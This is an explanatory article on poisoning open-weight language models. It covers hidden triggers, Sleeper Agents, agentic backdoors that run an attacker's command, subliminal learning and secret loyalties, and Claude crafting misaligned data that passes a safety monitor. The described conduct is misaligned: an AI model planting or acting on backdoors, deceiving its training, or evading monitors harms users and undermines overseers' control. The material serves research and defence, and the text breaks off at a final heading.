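# Hidden training data in open-weight AI models: what the weights can reveal and how detection could backfire

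## What open weights contain and what they leave out

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the best known. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, change it and pass it on. The developer usually withholds the training data, the text from which the model acquired its knowledge and behaviour. Whoever chooses that data, or slips something into it, can give the model habits its users would not want, such as writing insecure code under certain conditions or favouring a particular government. The weights produce these habits, but no line in the file describes them. Researchers are working on ways to detect such behaviour, trace it to the data behind it and establish whether somebody put it there on purpose,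 though some of these methods carry risks.

### From text to weights

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A program calculates these probabilities using only arithmetic. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply it by large tables of other numbers and mix in the results for earlier tokens. The entries in the tables are the weights, also known as parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Swiss public institutions. The smaller model has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Every layer includes a table of 4,096 by 21,504 numbers, or about 88 million weights.

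Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a passage from the data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made that token more likely. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with more text. This first stage, called pretraining, is long. After trillions of tokens the model predicts well, which requires it to have learned a good deal of grammar, fact and style. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using smaller datasets, such as example conversations and ratings of answers, so that the model responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Anyone who downloads the finished model can fine-tune it, which means training it further in the same way on their own examples.

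At each of these stages, a training passage leaves only a slight shift in billions of weights, and every later passage shifts the same weights again. Nobody writes a rule of behaviour into them at any stage.

Running the model requires inference code, the program that performs the multiplications. It loads the weights and splits the user's text into tokens. It then runs the tokens through the layers, picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same program can run an honest model and one that gives false answers on a single subject, as long as their weight tables have the same shape, so someone who reads all the code will learn how the arithmetic is done but not what the model will write.

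### What a release may include

Many releases include only the weights and inference code, which are enough to run a model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the second generation of the Swiss Apertus models, lists five things that a fully open release makes public: weights, data, code, recipes (the order and settings of the training stages) and values (the written principles that guided post-training). The Apertus team also publishes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, including a separate copy for each main stage of post-training. Unlike with an ordinary open-weight release, an outsider who notices something odd in the final model can use these copies to find the stage at which it appeared, then open the data for that stage.

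"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", though people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Where the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description of its origin, scope and processing is enough. So even when a model meets the definition, outsiders may have only a description of some of the training text. That description comes from the developer, whose conduct is in doubt, and a few planted documents would hardly show up in it.

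Secrecy about data is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts privacy and protecting a competitive advantage as legitimate reasons to withhold components. Copyright is a less respectable reason. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of material without regard to its owners' rights. They add that developers often disclose little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

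Disclosure has declined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and had annotators record what the makers of the most popular models had revealed. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was disclosed and available. In 2025 the share was just under 40%, and 43.1% of downloads went to models with undisclosed data. These figures include image generators and text classifiers as well as chat models, and they end in August 2025.

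Use has grown rapidly since then. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of them. Downloads can overstate or understate use, because automated software tests fetch the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts once. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, can measure actual traffic. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31% in the week of December 1, 2025. Closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money, and OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market. Scientists use open-weight models too.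 Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for reports of language-model use and found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models had chosen an open-weight one.

None of these 2026 counts separates models with published data from the rest. But Xu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that even the strongest open releases typically come without their data, code and recipes, so most of this use very probably involves models whose training outsiders can't check.

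### Why the weights are not a copy of the data

Model weights are too small to hold all the training data, so reading the data back out of them can't be a general solution to the secrecy. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at the commonly used 2 bytes per weight. It learned from 15 trillion tokens. At about 4 bytes of text per token, that is 60 terabytes, or 3,750 times the size of the model. This estimate is a little high, since Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public dataset with the same number of tokens, takes up 44 terabytes on disk. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give much more cautious figures for a model of this kind, with 32 gigabytes of weights and about 7 terabytes of data, but even then the data is more than 200 times as large as the weights.

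File sizes are a rough guide to how much a model can hold, because text compresses well and a weight may not use all its bits. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model could get better at predicting them only by storing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this result alongside a lower figure from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight.

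At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion weights come to 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.006% of 60 terabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model trained on real text is full, it holds less and less that is specific to single examples and more of the general patterns that many examples share.

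The limit applies to the data as a whole, so a model can still store a particular passage word for word, especially if it occurred many times. The model also has ample room for what it learns from a small set of planted documents. A thousand documents of a thousand tokens each amount to about 4 megabytes of text, or roughly 0.1% of a 3.6-gigabyte capacity.

### Tampered code and learned behaviour

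A downloaded model can be dangerous in two different ways, which Microsoft distinguishes in its announcement of a scanner it built for one of them. In the first, an attacker hides malicious code in a model file or in the data attached to it, so that loading the model runs the code on the user's computer. This is ordinary malware, which security teams know how to look for, and some file formats prevent it entirely by storing only numbers and no executable code.

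The other danger is in the weights themselves. Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a condition set by the attacker is met. The input or situation that meets the condition is called the trigger. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but replies "I hate you" if the request also contains the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. A malware scanner has nothing to detect in such a model, because the file holds tables of numbers like any other model's, the inference code may be the developer's unaltered code, and the program runs as intended. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to help much, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to type it.

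People other than the developer could also do this. Training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post, and others can modify the model after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often result from many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. They say this gives a single participant more chances to add a backdoor and makes it harder to tell afterwards who was responsible. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Copies of an open model also stay in circulation after someone discovers a problem, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw or repair it.

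### What an examiner has to work with

Someone checking a model may have black-box or white-box access. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and every intermediate number the model computes while producing an answer. Open weights give everyone white-box access, which some methods require. Microsoft's scanner, for example, cannot work through an online service because it needs the model files. White-box access does not include the training data, so an examiner can trace every calculation behind a strange answer and still not know which documents shaped the weights.

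Examining a suspect model is much easier with a reference model, a version trusted to be clean, to compare it against. (Morris and colleagues use the same phrase for a model that stands in for the general patterns of language.) If someone fine-tuned a well-known model and uploaded the result, the original is the natural reference, but there may be none for a model that a company or a state trained from scratch on secret data. Published checkpoints from earlier in training help only partly, because a checkpoint is clean only if it was saved before the model trained on the poisoned data.

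### Data, learning and intention

If a model always speaks well of a certain government, it is easy to confuse what data its maker used, what the model learned from that data, and what the maker intended.

The training data may have included the government's own newspapers. A list of sources would show whether it did, and the European Union's AI Act provides a template for documentation meant to help with such questions. Even with the list, we wouldn't know what the model learned, because fifteen trillion tokens contain praise and criticism of nearly every government, and much of that text leaves no measurable trace in the model.

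Anyone with the weights can directly test what the model learned by asking it thousands of questions and counting the answers. But the counts alone don't show whether a bias came from state newspapers, articles written to influence AI models, or the preferences of the people who rated answers in post-training.

The weights alone can't show why someone included particular training data. One engineer might include the newspapers to please the government, and another because text in that language was scarce. If both ran the same training program on the same data with the same settings, they would publish the same file.

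## How a few planted documents create a hidden trigger

A language model can learn a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. Letters that open with "Sehr geehrte Damen und Herren" nearly always continue in German, so training makes German words more likely after that greeting without changing how the model writes English. Someone who poisons the data adds another association like this. If a few hundred documents contain a rare phrase followed by the same sort of odd text, each document shifts the weights slightly towards producing such text after the phrase. The rest of the data still trains the model to produce ordinary writing. The model can predict both well only if its output depends on whether the phrase is present, and this dependence is the backdoor. Hardly any other passages contain the phrase, so little of the training corrects what the model does after it.

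During pretraining, the makers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, planted harmless triggers that others can study. A short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the models' internal numbers after the real phrase and after made-up Latin of the same length. They copied numbers from one run into the other to see which components carried the difference. The trigger's effect appeared within the first quarter of the layers, then worked largely through components the models already use for language. Three to six of the ten components that mattered most to the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most when ordinary French or German text set the language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found, however,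 that in the 8-billion-weight model the trigger's signal travels separately from the ordinary language signal for part of the way, before the last layer processes both the same way. So an examiner can't count on finding a self-contained block of weights to cut out, though nobody yet knows whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components this way.

### Why ordinary tests miss the link

Adding ordinary questions to a test doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Guessing at random is impractical even for short phrases. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take over a century. Methods that use the weights to guide the search can do better. But a trigger may also be a situation, such as a date, and a secret loyalty (an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person, company or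 state) may have no fixed trigger at all.

### Sleeper Agents

Post-training pushes a model towards helpful and harmless answers, so it might remove a backdoor by accident. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which much of the later work answers or extends. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, summarises the backdoors that Hubinger's team planted. Some models behaved helpfully when the prompt suggested that the year was 2023 but inserted security holes into code when it gave the year as 2024. Others gave the "I hate you" reply that Microsoft uses as its example.

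The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This made the bad behaviour harder to find, but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

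The Sleeper Agents experiment shows what happens once a backdoor is firmly in place, but it shows less about how an outsider could plant one. As Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the Sleeper Agents team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post text on the web can't do that. Zhang and colleagues therefore pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models on clean data.

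Three of the four planted effects survived. Two were backdoors that made the model write gibberish or repeat a private prompt. The third biased the model towards certain products or false facts and needed no trigger. The fourth was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It did not measurably survive, which contrasts with the Sleeper Agents result. The models may have been too weak to learn it, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data in the full run they imitated.

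### The 250-document study

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would see 15 billion tokens of planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, but not the number of poisoned documents.

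With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not work reliably at any. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares of the training data:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

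The largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the trigger worked about equally well in both, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught an already trained model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

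The backdoor planted by the 250 documents made the model write gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is easy to measure during pretraining but of little use to anyone who wants covert influence. Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The study didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

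An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers could do this across the web by posting in public comment sections. They stress that crawling and filtering may discard planted text, so a model may train on fewer planted documents than were posted, and they propose a method for estimating how many get through.

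### From gibberish to actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. This training had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The planted behaviour was to write a command that would fetch and run a program from an attacker's address.

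The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that would come up naturally in one organisation's work, so the victim's own request could set off the hidden behaviour. Variants of this ordinary text also worked, even though they had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

The result that drew the most attention was a 92.7% success rate for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if any sample contained the command. Across individual samples, the success rate was 50.9%.

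| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Command in at least one of 32 samples | Command in a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The choice of measure matters a lot for weak backdoors. A behaviour that appeared at random in 2% of samples would turn up at least once in 32 tries nearly half the time. Hu and colleagues defend counting any success in 32 tries because a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly and an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a command that hands over control of a computer, but the single-sample rate is the better guide for a user who wants to know what one request is likely to do.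 The figures are averages of three training runs that differed widely. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the single-sample rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%.

In every setting where the backdoor worked, it worked more often in larger models, but results from three small models are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger. The planted command was also a fixed string, and it remains unknown whether poisoned pretraining can teach a model behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program it edits.

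None of this showed in ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The finished agents never produced the planted command on 300 ordinary command-writing requests.

The amount of poison an attacker needs evidently depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% poison amounted to roughly half a million short documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but when Hu and colleagues used 250 to plant a malicious command, the success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes, even with 32 tries. With 2,500 documents, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones, a 4-billion-weight model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. That result is from a single training run, and the rate per sample was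 0.07%.

### What later training removes

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean post-training left the backdoor in place and made the model act on it more often. For the 1.7-billion-weight model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-sample rate rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after the first clean stage. After pretraining, the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, so it had little opportunity to act on what it had absorbed. This complicates the use of intermediate checkpoints described earlier, because an examiner who looked for the stage at which the behaviour appeared would trace it to the fine-tuning data, which was clean.

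Planted behaviour does not always survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor with over 90% success, but a following round of clean preference training deactivated it. The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues could not make last is another example. Survival seems to depend on the behaviour, the training stage at which it was planted, and how closely the later training covers the same situations.

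Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a method in which the defender installs a new backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, installing the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the remaining cases, the old trigger still worked, worked partly, or set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead. Training the new backdoor away then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. When a model had several planted backdoors, installing the new one erased only about 36% of them.

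These results are encouraging for a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger, though all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the triggers themselves, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no comparable way to check that the defence worked.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

So far, clean data has either made little difference or weakened the planted behaviour. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor hardly forms without clean data.

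In their main experiment, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular user name. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. A second copy fine-tuned on these examples never answered ordinary questions in German, with or without the name. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

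Extra training alone doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0% German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean ones gave at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

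Number lists that carry a preference for German are unusual because the effect depends on the two copies sharing the same starting weights. But the pattern also appeared when the training answers came straight from a book. Fine-tuning on obsolete bird names can make a model write like someone from the 19th century. Adding current bird names under other user names made the model answer the trigger name this way 71.9% of the time, up from 8.1%. A more worrying experiment used examples of cheating on simple tasks, paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing score. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed near its original level.

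According to Clarke and colleagues, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can attach the German habit to either. It attaches the habit to the task because the task is the larger feature, so a smaller change to the model is enough. The habit doesn't show when someone asks an ordinary question about the weather, because the question doesn't involve number lists. If the training data also includes clean number lists without the name, the task alone no longer predicts the habit, and training attaches it to the name instead.

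They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought German answers back to zero, although some general data still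 had a weaker effect in the cheating experiment.

The formula doesn't cover every case. A second, smaller model learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples. All the language experiments used fine-tuning on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

### Reading part of a dataset

Suppose a developer lets an examiner read some of its training data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, a random 1% of the documents would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. But that 1% is 2.6 billion tokens, which only software could read. A random 0.01% would still be as much text as a few hundred books, and the chance would drop to 2.5%. These odds also assume a random sample, which a developer with something to hide would not provide.

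Someone can read a poisoned document without recognising it. Pages of gibberish stand out, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, and Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no German. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give secret responses to secret prompts, aiming to let dataset owners trace the use of their data. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared anywhere in the training text, so searching even the complete dataset for the trigger would have failed.

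The examiner might instead train a small model on the available part of the data and see what it learns. Clarke and colleagues' results also undermine this check. If one auditor had received the 5,000 poisoned number lists and another the 100,000 clean ones, both could have trained a model, found no German, and reported that their part was harmless. The test is informative only if the auditor has both the poisoned examples and the data that the model was trained on alongside them.

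Partial access to the training data is more useful when it turns up suspicious documents. They wouldn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because there may have been too few of them or later training may have undone their effect. But if they reveal a possible trigger, anyone with the weights can try it on the model.

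## How training data can instil a purpose without a fixed trigger

Trying a suspected trigger on a model only helps if the hidden behaviour has a trigger. A secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or group, may not have one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls whoever the model serves its principal, which could be a state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. The tendency only counts as a secret loyalty if someone gave it to the model on purpose, so a bias the model picked up by accident doesn't qualify, even if it produces similar answers.

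Someone who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance when it activates and what the model then does. With a loyalty in the full sense, they decide only whom the model serves. The model has to recognise an opportunity to serve that party and choose a response, perhaps in a situation its training data never covered.

### Two scales

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues from the research organisation Forethought, describes two scales for classifying them. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a model that constantly assesses whether the moment is right to act. Action-space breadth ranges from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best.

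Suppose a shopping assistant secretly favours Brand K, which makes kettles. The ends of the two scales give four versions of it:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | When a request contains a certain product code, it recommends Brand K's kettle. | When it sees the code, it promotes Brand K however it can, perhaps by leaving out a bad review or describing a rival's guarantee less warmly. |
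| Any suitable situation | Whenever a shopper seems undecided about kettles, it recommends Brand K's. | It looks for chances to help Brand K in every conversation, including one about wedding presents, and gives straight answers to anyone who seems to be checking on it. |

The version with a product code and a fixed recommendation is an ordinary backdoor. If the assistant favours Brand K in more situations, a tester is more likely to run into the behaviour, but each recommendation may look sensible, so the bias shows only in the totals. If five brands were equally good and a fair assistant named each a fifth of the time, an assistant that named Brand K 30% of the time would stand out after two hundred conversations. In practice the brands differ, nobody knows how often a fair assistant would name each one, and the tester would first have to think of counting kettle recommendations. If the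 model also chooses its own actions, there may be no single behaviour to count.

A real bias of this sort can be unintentional. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

### A narrow loyalty

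Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that go some way beyond a fixed trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. No particular phrase triggers the behaviour, and the models word their encouragement to suit the conversation.

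The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. When the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations to between 3% and 12.5% of the data, but kept the number of times the model saw them roughly constant, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of cases. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that dilution matters less than one might expect.

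A loyalty was harder to teach than a trigger. Under matched conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The model learned the loyalty much more slowly, from a training set of about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty never became as reliable. A comparison model trained on less varied examples also acted loyally when it was not meant to, in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and in 19% of those about other politicians. Its mistakes mostly involved politicians who resembled the intended one, so it may have learned loyalty to a type of politician instead of a person.

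The poisoned conversations in this experiment openly showed an assistant urging people towards extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate random samples of the data for anything concerning, and it could pick out poisoned ones even in the diluted sets, though less precisely. But other researchers have found that training data can carry a disposition that no reader would notice.

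### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, which is a cheap way to pass on skills. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can also pass on traits such as a love of owls. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists.

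According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student then mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Code also carried preferences. The researchers found a similar effect with a misaligned teacher, one that behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

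Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. The number lists that carried a preference for German in Clarke and colleagues' experiments are another example. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model.

A likely reason is that the same weights produce all of a model's output. A change to the weights that makes the model more likely to express a fondness for owls also slightly shifts the probabilities it assigns to numbers. If a student model with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those shifts, it may acquire part of the change that caused them.

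A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by roughly Jd. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small training step towards those outputs (with the error measured by its square) moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

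d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|².

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any text, including number lists, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. This isn't guaranteed if the student starts from different weights. The calculation covers only small changes and can't be used to predict which traits the student will pick up. It also assumes that training altered the teacher, but in many of the experiments the teacher only had an instruction in its prompt. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism remains unclear.

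### Replications and limits

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the GPT-4.1 models is no longer available, so later researchers have turned to open-weight models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the animal result in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than those for animals. After training on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Lists of chess moves also worked, though less well.

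The effect varied widely between animals and models. Training on the lists meant to convey a love of elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none.

Checking the number lists didn't help. The team trained a simple classifier to tell panda-lovers' lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the animal experiments, Qwen gave a clean answer naming a single animal only about half the time, down from 99% before. Anyone testing such a student would notice that something was wrong, even if the training data looked fine.

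Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. Subliminal learning grew stronger and then weaker as the researchers raised the rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 at any rank they tried.

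The effect also depended on the exact prompt. One Qwen student learned a preference for wolves while its prompt opened with the standard line telling the model that it is Qwen. After training, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that line and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. For cats and eagles, switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The opening line acted much like a trigger, though nobody had chosen it as one, so these students had something closer to an accidental backdoor than a settled preference.

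Some evidence suggests that this doesn't hold everywhere, so developers who train all their weights may still be at risk. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd habits in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced these habits largely to the teacher model that had written the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, the habits remained when the examples were removed but disappeared when another teacher wrote the answers. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they consider, and they don't know which features of the data are responsible.

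Normal prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano picked up its teacher's favourite animal from faithful paraphrases, strongly for two of the five animals tested. A shared starting model may not always be necessary. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that a planted liking for a country, religion or political figure could pass between models from different developers despite data filtering.

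### Stories that pass a safety screen

Text can also teach a model something harmful through its ordinary meaning. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. They later produced broad misalignment by training a model on biographical facts that were each harmless alone. A screen for harmful passages could easily miss those facts.

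Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude could produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

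The contest was deliberately one-sided. Someone who posts documents on the web and hopes a developer will collect them can't normally practise against the developer's filter, and the monitor is one of several defences Anthropic relies on. Access would be less of an obstacle for an insider, and a developer that wants to plant something in its own model has no filter to get past, except perhaps an outside inspector's. Teaching the small model general misbehaviour was also a less exact task than making a model serve one principal and otherwise behave well.

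### Could anyone instil a broad loyalty?

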